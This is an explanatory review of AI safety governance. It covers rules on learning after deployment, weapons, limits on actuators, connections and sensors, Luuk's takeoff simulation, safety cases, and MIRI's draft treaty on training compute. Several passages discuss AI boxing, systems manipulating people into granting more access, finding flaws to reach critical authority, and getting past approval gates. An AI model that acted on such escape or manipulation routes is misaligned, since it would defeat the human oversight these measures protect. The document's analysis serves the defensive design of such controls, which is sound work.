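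Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays. It might plan to retrain the software for new models of scanner, and promise to release a new version only if that version still finds a stated share of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one. The guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, so the FDA allows on-line learning within bounds.

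The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, takes a similar position on machines. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, so manufacturers cannot certify them alone. An example would be a system that learns to recognise people near a robot arm and stops the arm when they come too close.

The regulation also limits what learning may change. A machine's control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set limits for the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. People must also be able to correct the machine at any time. The regulation resembles a combination rule, because it is strictest where learning controls a safety function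 in a machine that can hurt someone.

The AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning in use, subject to two main conditions. Developers must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later learning. A hiring tool would have this problem if it learned from the people a firm hired on the tool's advice. The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the original assessment. How far a system can change without a new assessment therefore depends on how precise the provider's plan is, and a plan that promised only "improved accuracy" would set hardly any limit.

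### Weapons that learn after activation

Governments and humanitarian organisations have taken a stricter position on weapons, where an unexpected change could alter whom a system attacks. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A weapon that changed how it selected targets after activation would be a clear candidate for that ban.

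China has proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and lists five characteristics of them: lethality, the absence of human intervention, no means of stopping the weapon, indiscriminate effects, and evolution. China uses "evolution" to mean that the device learns by interacting with its environment and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five characteristics, a learning weapon with an off switch would not be prohibited. The Red Cross's criterion does not have this gap, because unpredictability alone is enough to prohibit a weapon.

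A non-binding political declaration on military AI, which the United States launched in 2023, permits learning. Under it, states should make sure, for example through monitoring, that a self-learning system's critical safety features have not degraded. That condition is similar to the civilian rules, although each state judges its own compliance with the declaration.

The main UN negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group of experts there has a mandate to draft elements of an instrument in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. As of early October 2026, no treaty specifically bans weapons that learn after activation.

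### The safety case against freezing

A frozen system can also become less safe as the conditions around it change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems trained by reinforcement learning should never stop learning. They limit this claim to "measurable deployment", where a system lacks the capacity or resources to find the best possible policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal in use, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggestion. A program that has provably solved checkers can stop learning, because it has nothing left to improve.

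They identify four kinds of change that a frozen system will meet:

- Its own actions alter the world, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like.
- Outside conditions alter, because of seasons, markets or ageing hardware.
- The people in charge adopt new goals or safety requirements.
- Situations arise that did not appear in training.

Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement becomes less accurate over time as its joints wear. Behdin and colleagues conclude that a fixed policy will either degrade or need human intervention, and that both carry safety risks. They see learning as one way to keep a system safe, and suggest that it could also help systems adapt to new safety laws.

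The researchers measured degradation themselves in a simulation called Rusting Pendulum. Software has to swing a rod upright and hold it there by applying a turning force at the hinge. At each step, the simulation subtracts *b* × *ω* from the rod's angular acceleration, where *ω* is its angular velocity and *b* is a friction coefficient. As the hinge "rusts", *b* grows roughly with the square of elapsed time. One agent learned throughout a 250,000-step run. The researchers saved a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning.

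With an ordinary hinge, the later frozen copies did as well as the learner. With a rusting hinge, the frozen copies had not learned to push hard enough to overcome the added friction, and their performance fell while the learner's stayed close to the best possible. The researchers found the same trend over 30 runs. The experiment clearly shows how a frozen policy can fail, but the researchers chose how fast the hinge rusted, so the result can't be used to estimate how quickly real systems become unsafe. The learner could also make mistakes without hurting anyone, which would not be true of a crane.

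Their field evidence shows benefits from learning but does not measure how frozen systems get worse over time. Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and repeats a cycle of release and data collection every 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reported that a version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began using online learning to match drivers with passengers, and credited it with millions of extra rides a year and shorter pickup waits. Neither result is about safety, and a bad code suggestion is much easier to reject than a bad movement by a machine.

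Behdin and colleagues also accept that periodic retraining is a form of learning. They object to it mainly because people decide when and how to retrain, and people may be slow or may not know enough. That decision is valuable to a safety regulator because it is an opportunity to test the new version. Both sides accept that a system has to change eventually, so their disagreement is partly about timing. The FAA requires assurance before each change takes effect, while Behdin and colleagues would let the system adapt first and rely on monitoring to catch mistakes.

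Whether it is safer to freeze a system or let it learn in use depends on how fast conditions change compared with how long testing takes. If a joint takes years to wear and a new version takes a month to approve, freezing and retraining reduces safety only slightly. If conditions change every hour, an approved version may already be out of date on release. The safety of learning in use also depends on the reward signal. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor can feed misleading information into the learning, in which case adapting would make the worn machine worse. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch to if the learner behaves unexpectedly. Lyft ran extensive experiments, alternating between the old and new policies in real operation, before it introduced its system worldwide.

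### Updates approved in advance

A middle course is to let a system change only within limits that someone has already approved. The FDA's plans and the AI Act's exemption for planned changes take this approach in law. The Oxford essay suggests some technical versions. A regulator could set a maximum distance between the current model and the one that evaluators tested, and require a new evaluation whenever the model exceeds it. Developers could keep detailed logs of what a system learned, separate the components that produce safe behaviour from those that learn, or let regulators monitor the model's behaviour continuously. The essay says that none of these ideas is fully developed.

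A limit on distance has an obvious difficulty, which is that a small change in parameters can sometimes cause a large change in behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore start from the behaviour. They choose a requirement, such as an error rate of no more than 10% on a task, and look for a region of parameter values in which every possible model meets it. In their notation, a region *T* is safe if, for every set of parameters *θ′* in *T*:

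E[*φ*(*θ′*, *x*, *y*)] ≤ *δ*

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer, *φ* is a score for which lower is better, and *δ* is the worst average score the developer will accept. E means the average over the kind of data on which the model originally trained. A safe region exists only if the original model meets the requirement. If it does, a region containing only that model is safe, but restricting the model to it amounts to freezing the model. The aim is to find the largest safe region, so that the model has room to learn.

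The method gives each parameter a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and its permitted range is 0.45 to 0.58. If a training step would raise it to 0.63, the software sets it to 0.58. The guarantee holds for any training data and any training method, so even a malicious user could not push the model out of the safe region. A model that learns several tasks in turn must stay within the safe regions of all the earlier tasks.

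To check a region, the method calculates the worst output that any permitted combination of parameters could produce for each test example. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the model normally. It also needs a safety margin, because a sample of examples may be easier than the full range of cases. For an error rate, with *N* examples and a probability *β* that the guarantee is wrong, the margin is:

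√(ln(1/*β*) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 examples and *β* = 0.05, the margin is about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee a true error rate of at most 10%, the worst error rate on the sample must therefore be no more than about 6.1%. With 10,000 examples, the margin falls to about 1.2 points, and the worst error rate on the sample can be as high as about 8.8%.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image-recognition tasks, hate-speech detection and the classification of reviews in several languages. In one test, a small network learned five pairs of handwritten digits in sequence. The method was competitive with existing ways of preventing forgetting and, unlike most of them, guaranteed a minimum accuracy. In a test with photographs, the researchers trained a larger network on the first task and then let only its final layer change.

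The guarantees become looser as networks grow deeper and wider. In a very deep network, the early layers may have almost no permitted range, which effectively freezes them. The researchers say useful guarantees for large models require careful design. A developer must also be able to express the requirement as a score on data. That is feasible for a component that recognises people near a machine, but much harder for a chatbot that must never help with a weapon, because nobody can list all the ways of requesting that help.

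Even where the method works, it guarantees performance only on the kind of data used for the original task. For the rusting pendulum, the manufacturer could use it to show that an updated policy still handled a clean hinge, but would need new tests to show that the policy would handle next year's friction.

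## The case for restricting actuators, connections and sensors first

People who would restrict access first argue that what a system can reach matters more than whether it learns. A frozen model that controls a boiler's fuel valve could cause an explosion on its first day of use, while a model that learns constantly but only prints suggestions cannot move the valve. Freezing a system also preserves any faults the testers missed. Restricting its access limits the damage even when the tests were wrong, or when somebody uses the system for a purpose the testers never considered.

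In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply similar reasoning to the most extreme risks. They argue that a system's effects depend on what it can do, what people allow it to do, who uses it and what safeguards surround it. Severe harm does not require hostile intentions, and people can cause it with a system that has little autonomy.

### Early proposals for confinement

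The idea of isolating AI is older than today's chatbots. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed proposals for "AI boxing", which means keeping an artificial general intelligence in a closed environment and preventing it from communicating with the outside without permission. One proposal would let people ask only "safe questions", whose answers they could have found without help. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments could ask which to try first, since the answer would only save time. Other proposals would put the system in a virtual world and watch how it behaved, or leave tempting resources in places it was forbidden to enter.

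All these designs have to let some information out, because no one could observe a system in a perfectly sealed box, and any useful answer affects the people who read it. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that outside constraints might buy time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. They still saw confinement as a worthwhile first line of defence, though they worried that it might give researchers a false sense of security. Much of the present case for access limits concerns weaker systems, for which a barrier can be useful even if it couldn't withstand a superintelligence.

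### Limiting actuators

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to manage its heating boiler. Under the strictest limit, the system only displays a recommended burner setting, and an operator turns the dial. The system isn't wired to the burner, so neither a software fault nor an intruder can change the setting directly.

With human release, the AI system is wired to the burner, but a separate controller holds each command until an operator approves it. The operator no longer has to copy settings by hand, but the protection now depends on the operator's attention and on keeping the controller out of the AI system's reach. A system that adjusts the burner every ten seconds issues 8,640 commands a day, too many for anyone to consider each one. Human release therefore suits rare and serious commands, such as restarting the boiler after a fault, better than continuous control.

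A hardware interlock blocks a dangerous action whatever command it receives. On a boiler, a heat-sensitive switch could cut off the fuel when the water passes a set temperature, without using any software. Below that temperature, the AI system can adjust the burner as often as it likes. Engineers have to foresee each hazard, though. This switch would prevent overheating but wouldn't stop the system from shutting the boiler down in winter.

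Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, argues for keeping some safeguards analog. AI is software on chips that people control, and it can cause physical action only through digitised equipment, so it cannot operate a switch that only a hand can move. Tao applies the same reasoning to the chips' power supply. The argument works only if people leave the switch alone, and Tao accepts that this would be extremely hard to enforce because so many people use AI, their motives differ, and AI is becoming more persuasive.

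Official guidance for industrial plants assumes that many owners will connect AI to their equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the joint work of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical processes, such as power stations and water treatment. The American Hospital Association (2025) points out that hospitals have it too, in their energy, ventilation and life-safety systems. It summarises the four principles as follows:

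1. Understand the particular risks of bringing AI into these systems.
2. Assess the business case for using AI there, and manage the security of the plant's data.
3. Set up governance and ways of checking that the AI is safe.
4. Build safety and security practices into the AI and the equipment that uses it.

The second principle allows an owner to conclude that a plant doesn't need AI at all. CISA's two examples of the risks are models of the industrial process that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety process. An interlock outside the AI system's reach protects directly against a bypass but only partially against drift, because a drifting model can waste fuel or wear out a pump for months without crossing any limit that trips the interlock.

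Owners have a reason to loosen these limits when acting faster gives them an advantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of trading programs that act within fractions of a second, which leaves no time for a person to approve each trade. They expected that systems built only to answer questions would rarely stay that way for long.

### Limiting external connections

The simplest limit on connections is to have none. The hospital could run the boiler system on a computer with no network cable and no radio, and a technician would bring updates on a memory stick. Nobody could attack the system over a network, and it could not send anything out by itself. The memory stick could still carry data in and out, but only slowly, and the hospital could inspect it.

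A one-way link lets data travel in a single direction. Engineers can build one from an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so that the hardware has no return path. The direction decides what the link prevents:

| Link | What still works | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward only | Head office sees the boiler's temperature | Commands or hostile instructions arriving over the link | Leaks of the hospital's data |
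| Inward only | The system receives weather forecasts | Leaks, and commands from the system to outside equipment | Hostile instructions hidden in incoming data |

A system with only a one-way inward link receives whatever the sender chooses and cannot search for more. With a one-way link in either direction, the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived. These limits hardly matter for controlling a boiler, but they would make a web-browsing agent useless.

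A list of approved destinations is the weakest of these limits and disturbs normal work least. A firewall, which is equipment or software that filters network traffic, lets the system contact only the addresses on the list. How much this limits the system depends on what those addresses can do. An approved mail server, for example, lets it reach everyone with an email address, while a weather service gives it forecasts. The operator therefore has to check what each destination can pass on and to whom, and check again when a supplier adds features. A later section discusses whether such barriers hold around capable agents.

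### Limiting sensor input

The strictest limit on sensors is to allow no live data, and a milder one is to delay the data. An electricity trader's system that received prices a day late could still study how demand follows the weather, but it could not tell whether the price was rising now. The delay has to be long compared with how quickly the monitored process changes, so a one-day delay that would restrict a system trading electricity would barely affect one managing a forest.

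Designers can also restrict modalities, meaning the kinds of data a system takes in or produces, such as text, images or sound. A delivery robot that measures distances with a laser can steer round people without being able to recognise their faces or read the papers on a desk. Restricting the modality often impairs the robot less than removing the sensor altogether, because the robot keeps the information its job requires.

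A system without current information has more trouble choosing a target or a moment to act. It also has more trouble carrying out a long harmful plan, because each step depends on the result of the one before, and the system may not know whether a valve opened or an operator noticed.

Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a system unaware of human beings would be less likely to manipulate them, but also much more limited in the tasks it could do. Removing a chatbot's camera would not make it unaware of people if it has already learned about them from human writing.

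Sensor limits can also make a machine less safe. A robot arm without a camera can't steer around the person beside it, and a boiler without a thermometer may overheat. A system that keeps its actuators usually needs sensors to detect when it should stop. The case for restricting sensors is therefore strongest when a system has no direct physical control, or when it can work safely without the data.

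### Control, knowledge and intelligence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the argument for access limits into a formal model. Its three quantities have specific meanings:

- Control (*C*) is the set of actions a system can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access.
- Knowledge (*K*) is the relevant information it can use without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Breaking into a database to learn something counts as an increase in control.
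- Intelligence (*I*) is how well it picks out hypotheses that prove correct, compared with another system that has the same knowledge and computing budget.

Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and writes a system's competence, or power to affect the world, as:

*IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The first term covers discoveries that need intelligence, the second covers known procedures that a system can follow without being clever, and the third covers the effects of authority alone. Take a system with *I* = 0.9, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.8. The terms are 0.36, 0.40 and 0.80, which add up to 1.56. Halving intelligence lowers the total to 1.38, halving knowledge lowers it to 1.18, and halving control lowers it to 0.78.

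Control always ranks highest in this comparison because it appears in every term. Luuk describes the sum as an accounting device and does not claim that it measures real systems. The sum makes the argument's assumptions clear, but it is not evidence that control matters most. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying capability, autonomy and access in one universal formula, because their importance depends on how the harm occurs.

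Luuk's main target is the "fast takeoff" argument, in which a superintelligent system gains catastrophic power within minutes or weeks. According to Luuk, a fast catastrophe of this kind follows if all of these conditions hold:

1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or acquires it quickly.
3. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over something capable of catastrophe.
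4. Knowledge and control together make it competent to cause the catastrophe.
5. It quickly uses that competence to do harm.

Limits on sensors and on connections to outside information make the second condition harder to meet, and limits on actuators and outgoing connections do the same for the third. The chain describes one kind of disaster, and Luuk accepts that catastrophes could also happen slowly or by accident.

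### How much intelligence speeds up a search

To estimate how much intelligence helps, Luuk imagines an agent choosing hypotheses to test from a pool. A fraction *r* of them are productive, meaning that they would improve the agent's abilities. Intelligence is now a number *β* between 0 and 1. With probability *β*, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive one is:

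*π*(*β*) = *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*

The speed-up *M* of a more intelligent agent over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances:

*M* = [*β*_high + (1 − *β*_high)*r*] / [*β*_low + (1 − *β*_low)*r*]

Suppose *β* is 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for the other, and 5% of the hypotheses are productive. The better agent's chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. The weaker agent's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. Dividing the first by the second gives a speed-up of about 6.2.

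If half of the hypotheses are productive, the same calculation gives only 1.7, because random choices often succeed. As productive hypotheses become rarer, *M* rises towards an upper limit of *β*_high / *β*_low, which is 9 for these two agents however hard the problem is.

### The six simulated scenarios

Luuk then ran a simulation with 100 real hypotheses, some of which an agent could test only after confirming others. Most scenarios added "noise" hypotheses that could never lead anywhere. Every test took time, whether or not it succeeded. Some scenarios also had gates at the ten hypotheses that the most others depended on, where the agent had to wait for authorisation. A gated test took 20 times as long as an ordinary one in the digital scenario and 5 times as long in the physical one.

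| Scenario | Time per test | Noise hypotheses per real one | Known at the start | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 1 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 1 | 3 | 70% | 0 |
| Digital | 1 | 9 | 10% | 0 |
| Digital with gates | 1 | 9 | 10% | 10 |
| Physical | 100 | 9 | 10% | 0 |
| Physical with gates | 100 | 9 | 10% | 10 |

Five agents, ranging from almost random to perfect, each went through every scenario 100 times, for a total of 3,000 runs. The next table gives the average time that the "random" (*β* = 0.0009), "regular" (*β* = 0.1) and "superintelligent" (*β* = 0.9) agents took to make every gain available to them.

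| Scenario | Random | Regular | Superintelligent | Speed-up over random | Speed-up over regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 22.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 300 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 22.8 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 814 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 77.2 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 927 | 146 | 51.5 | 18.0 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 80,626 | 8,753 | 979 | 82.4 | 8.9 |
| Physical with gates | 79,062 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 42.8 | 5.5 |

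The speed-ups all stay below their ceilings of 9 over the regular agent and 1,000 over the random one. They differ from the formula's result for the starting pool because hypotheses leave the pool as agents test them, so *r* keeps changing.

In the two scenarios that start with 70% of the knowledge, noise raises the superintelligent agent's speed-up over the regular agent from 1.8 to 7.5, even though the superintelligent agent takes slightly longer than it does without noise. The ratio grows because the regular agent wastes more time. Luuk concludes that a large speed-up from intelligence does not imply fast progress, especially where every test requires a slow physical experiment.

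Gates reduce the largest speed-up from 77.2 to 18.0 in the digital scenario and from 82.4 to 42.8 in the physical one. The superintelligent agent weighs each hypothesis's benefit against what testing it requires, so it does the least demanding tests first and leaves the gates until last, when it can do little except wait.

Part of this fall is simple arithmetic. If one worker needs 100 hours and another needs 10, the second is ten times as fast. If both must wait another 20 hours, the times become 120 and 30, and the second is only four times as fast. In the digital scenario, the gates added 113 units to the random agent's average time and 41 to the superintelligent agent's. Luuk's finding that gates slow the best agent most is therefore true only proportionally, since the superintelligent agent's time rose 4.9-fold and the random agent's rose 14%.

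### What the simulation can support

Several of the results follow from how Luuk built the model. *M* has a ceiling because Luuk treats intelligence only as the ability to choose better what to test. In the model, a superintelligent agent cannot invent a faster experiment or settle ten questions with one test. Luuk calls the fixed time per test the model's strongest structural commitment, and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster. Similarly, a perfect agent needs about 95 times as long in the physical scenario as in the digital one mainly because each physical test takes 100 times as long.

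The most important assumption for policy is that no agent in the simulation can trick, bribe or break its way past a gate. The results therefore describe what gates do if they hold, and cannot show that they would hold against a system trying to get through.

The simulation's support for limiting access rather than intelligence is also weaker than it first appears. Without gates, replacing the superintelligent agent with the regular one lengthens the digital search from 10.5 units to 90.3, while keeping the superintelligent agent and adding gates lengthens it only to 51.5. The difference is larger in the physical scenario, where the search takes 8,753 units with the regular agent and 1,846 with gates. Luuk acknowledges that lowering intelligence causes substantial delays in every scenario, but gives other reasons for preferring access limits. If takeoff were fast, nobody could reduce a running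 system's intelligence in time, and if it were slow, access limits would have time to work. A less intelligent system is also less useful, and can still do damage if it has wide authority or good instructions.

The evidence on knowledge is mixed. Luuk argues that starting with less knowledge lengthens the search even for superintelligent agents. This holds in the physical scenarios, but in the digital scenario without gates, the superintelligent agent started with 10% of the knowledge and finished in 10.5 units, sooner than the 13.1 it needed when it started with 70%. The scenarios also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of knowledge. Luuk reports a more closely matched test in which less initial knowledge did cause delay, but gives no figures for it, and the agents ended with different levels of ability.

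Luuk repeated the simulation with four sets of random numbers and found the same ordering of scenarios and agents each time, so the ordering was not an accident of one run. The repeats do not show that real systems would behave the same way. Luuk, the only author, presents the simulation as an illustration and calls for tests on working agents.

The model is indirectly relevant to learning. The simulated agents learn throughout, since each confirmed hypothesis adds to what they know, and the model works the same whether they store the results in parameters or in notes. A rule against on-line learning would still allow an agent with frozen parameters and an external memory to run the same search. Slowing the tests or blocking access to them would affect both kinds of agent.

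### Access limits in a safety case

A developer who relies on an access limit has to convince somebody that it works. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the claims that developers make in safety cases. Four kinds of claim correspond closely to limits on access. The examples below paraphrase the paper's, and the last column lists what an assessor might check.

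| Claim | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation-limited | The system cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment | Trace every wire and data path to the equipment |
| Access-limited | It cannot connect to external databases or internet addresses | Try to make connections from inside the system |
| Tool-use-limited | It can run only approved tools in an isolated environment | Try to start a forbidden program through an approved one |
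| Modality-limited | It handles text only, not images, audio or video | Inspect the input and output components, including file converters |

Lee and colleagues call these claims control-based, because they depend on design choices outside the model. Intrinsic claims depend on the model's own behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If a separate filter does the refusing, the claim is control-based. Access limits are appealing partly because an assessor can check that a cable is missing without understanding the model, whereas evidence about refusals comes from trying prompts or studying the model's internal workings.

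In the supporting argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause serious harm, shows that something restricts it, and shows that nobody will remove the restriction or steal the model's parameters and run them elsewhere. The last part is easy to neglect. A claim about what a system can reach can go out of date, just as an evaluation of a learning system can, because a technician may connect a cable or a manager may approve a new tool. Lee and colleagues found that at most about a tenth of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

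Such arguments also depend on their premises. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a system without external network access cannot leak sensitive data. That follows only if data has no other way to leave. If staff take printed reports home, the system's data can leave with them, so the safety case must also cover the reports.

### People and other software as actuators

The main objection to isolating a system is that people can act for it. A system that only answers questions still changes the world when somebody follows its advice, as the waterworks engineer did by copying a wrong figure from the screen. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a warning that as doctors grew to trust APACHE, a program that advises them, they might start following its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly difficult to challenge. Officials may also prefer to follow a system's recommendation because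 doing so protects them from blame if things go wrong.

A system might also manipulate people into giving it more access. Luuk replies that persuading one person need not be enough. An organisation can divide authority between several people, confirm requests through a separate channel and require a hardware key for serious actions, so that no single employee, whether persuaded or compromised, can hand over control of a power station.

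This works better against manipulation than against honest reliance on bad advice. Suppose two engineers must each approve a change, and each misses a dangerous one 10% of the time. If they judge independently, both will miss it 1% of the time. If both consult the same AI system before signing, its mistake may mislead them both, and the figure could be close to 10% again. The second approval then adds much less protection unless that engineer has another source of information, such as a separate gauge. Asking the system only safe questions would also reduce the danger, because people could check the answers themselves, but they would lose the answers that only the system could find.

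Other software can act for an isolated system too, with less judgement than a person. If the hospital's maintenance program automatically loads a schedule that the AI system wrote, the AI system controls whatever the program controls. A limit on actuators therefore has to apply to the system's output until that output reaches an independent check. Otherwise a designer could comply by putting an ordinary program between the AI system and the actuator.

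### Purely digital work

Luuk's argument is weakest where the work takes place entirely on computers. Tests there can be fast, cheap and numerous, and the result of a search can take effect immediately. The superintelligent agent finishes the digital search in 10.5 units of time, against 979 for the physical one. An agent that gets past its access limits could therefore act before anybody responds. Luuk's real examples of this danger are financial transfers at machine speed and changes to cloud computers by anyone with the right credentials.

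Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop" for the most serious digital actions. A company could require two people with physical keys to approve a change to its main servers, or impose a waiting period that no software can shorten. The gates in the digital scenario represent such measures.

A more fundamental objection is that every complex system may contain a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if this is true, access limits would ultimately fail and safety would depend on the AI's own goals. But an attacker would still have to find the flaw, have the means to exploit it and finish before the defenders reacted, and whether it could do all three depends on the installation.

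Delays also have to be selective. A bank can hold a large transfer overnight while two employees check it, but it can't do the same for every card payment. An agent that can cause harm through many small payments would never be delayed. Companies have commercial reasons to give agents broad permissions and remove approval steps that slow them down. Luuk recognises this as an obstacle to the whole approach.

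## Two rival approaches: limits on training and rules on use

A hospital that keeps its boiler system off the network limits only what its own copy of an AI model can reach. If somebody steals the model and runs it elsewhere, the stolen copy has whatever tools, connections and motors the thief gives it. Some people conclude that access limits come too late and that governments should stop developers from training dangerous models. Others would let people build and connect what they like, and apply the law to how they use a system and to the injuries it causes.

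### Why a finished model is hard to contain

The case for restricting training rests largely on a difference in hardware. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, while a handful are enough to run it. A government that wants to prevent training can watch a fairly small number of large data centres. Containing a finished model is much harder, because the government would have to watch every small cluster of chips that could run it.

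Models are also easy to copy. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training itself produces many copies, because developers spread a model over many chips and save versions as they go. A developer that deleted a dangerous model in good faith could not prove to a rival country that no copy remained, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

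Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this argument to "catastrophically dangerous" models. These include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to build a model that would, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A frozen model in a sealed room can therefore qualify, because somebody could steal and modify it.

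Once such a model exists, governments can restrain it either by looking for forbidden work, such as the design of biological weapons, or by checking that chips run only approved models. Both methods require finding and monitoring even small clusters. The argument is much weaker for ordinary hazards. A hospital whose model can at worst overheat a boiler has little reason to care how many copies exist in other buildings.

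### The MIRI agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty based on this reasoning. They also work at MIRI, and they want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The main limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses in training:

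| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

The prohibition would have stopped some models that already existed when the treaty was drafted. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they chose a low compute threshold to leave a margin for error.

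To enforce the limits, countries would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. On fairly generous assumptions, they perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At that rate, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of this size could therefore train a small model, but training a prohibited one would be impractically slow.

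Existing AI services could continue under the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Many of these were free to download, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The agreement leaves them legal and limits only how much more anyone may train them. Data centres could stay privately owned and keep running the models, and owners of smaller clusters could use their chips remotely after moving them to a larger site.

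Inspectors would need to distinguish running a model from training one. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than running a model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow models to run. This limits the connections between chips rather than the AI system's contact with the outside world. If inspectors could not verify how a facility was using its chips, the owner would have to switch them off. Public access to existing services would therefore depend on the inspections working.

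The treaty would treat some of the systems in earlier sections differently than an access rule would. It allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the training limit, although a car has the actuators, sensors and often the network link that an access rule covers. It also counts any process that optimises a model's parameters as training, which includes on-line learning. A robot fleet could keep learning on the job if its updates used little computing power. The treaty would still have to specify how to add up small updates, since a system that learns for years might never have one large training run.

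### Why the agreement restricts research

A cap on computing power becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 81 over four years. A model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would then take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 chips could supply in nine days. Barnett cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year, which would produce the same reduction in just over a year.

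The agreement therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. Training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose systems or greatly reduce the computation they need.
2. Ways to spread training over many sites, or otherwise to evade the limits.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

An international body would sort this research into work it monitors and work it bans. Researchers could not publish or teach banned work. They could still develop AI for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or a robot's task, as long as it did not advance general abilities. An earlier version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same limits on computing power but a wider research ban, which covers any research into forms of AI other than machine learning and even improvements in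 how efficiently people can use leading models.

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They acknowledge that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more. Their plan permits existing models partly because, in August 2025, these models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. If that changed, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would make the agreement much less simple.

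### Banning precursors rather than outcomes

A law against "AI that could cause human extinction" would give inspectors nothing definite to look for. If only the disaster itself could prove that a system was banned, the law would take effect too late. There is a good legal argument for instead banning identifiable precursors, meaning the materials, activities or abilities that make the disaster possible. Nuclear inspectors, for example, watch for quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and do not have to decide whether a weapon could end civilisation.

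Courts often work with vague terms, and society can survive an occasional wrong verdict about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but a ban on superintelligence might not allow for even one mistake. Vagueness also helps a company's lawyers find a reading that permits what the company wants to do, and if the only penalty is a fine, the company may treat it as a business expense.

The MIRI agreement defines superintelligence by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. It then presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove only that a developer exceeded the limits.

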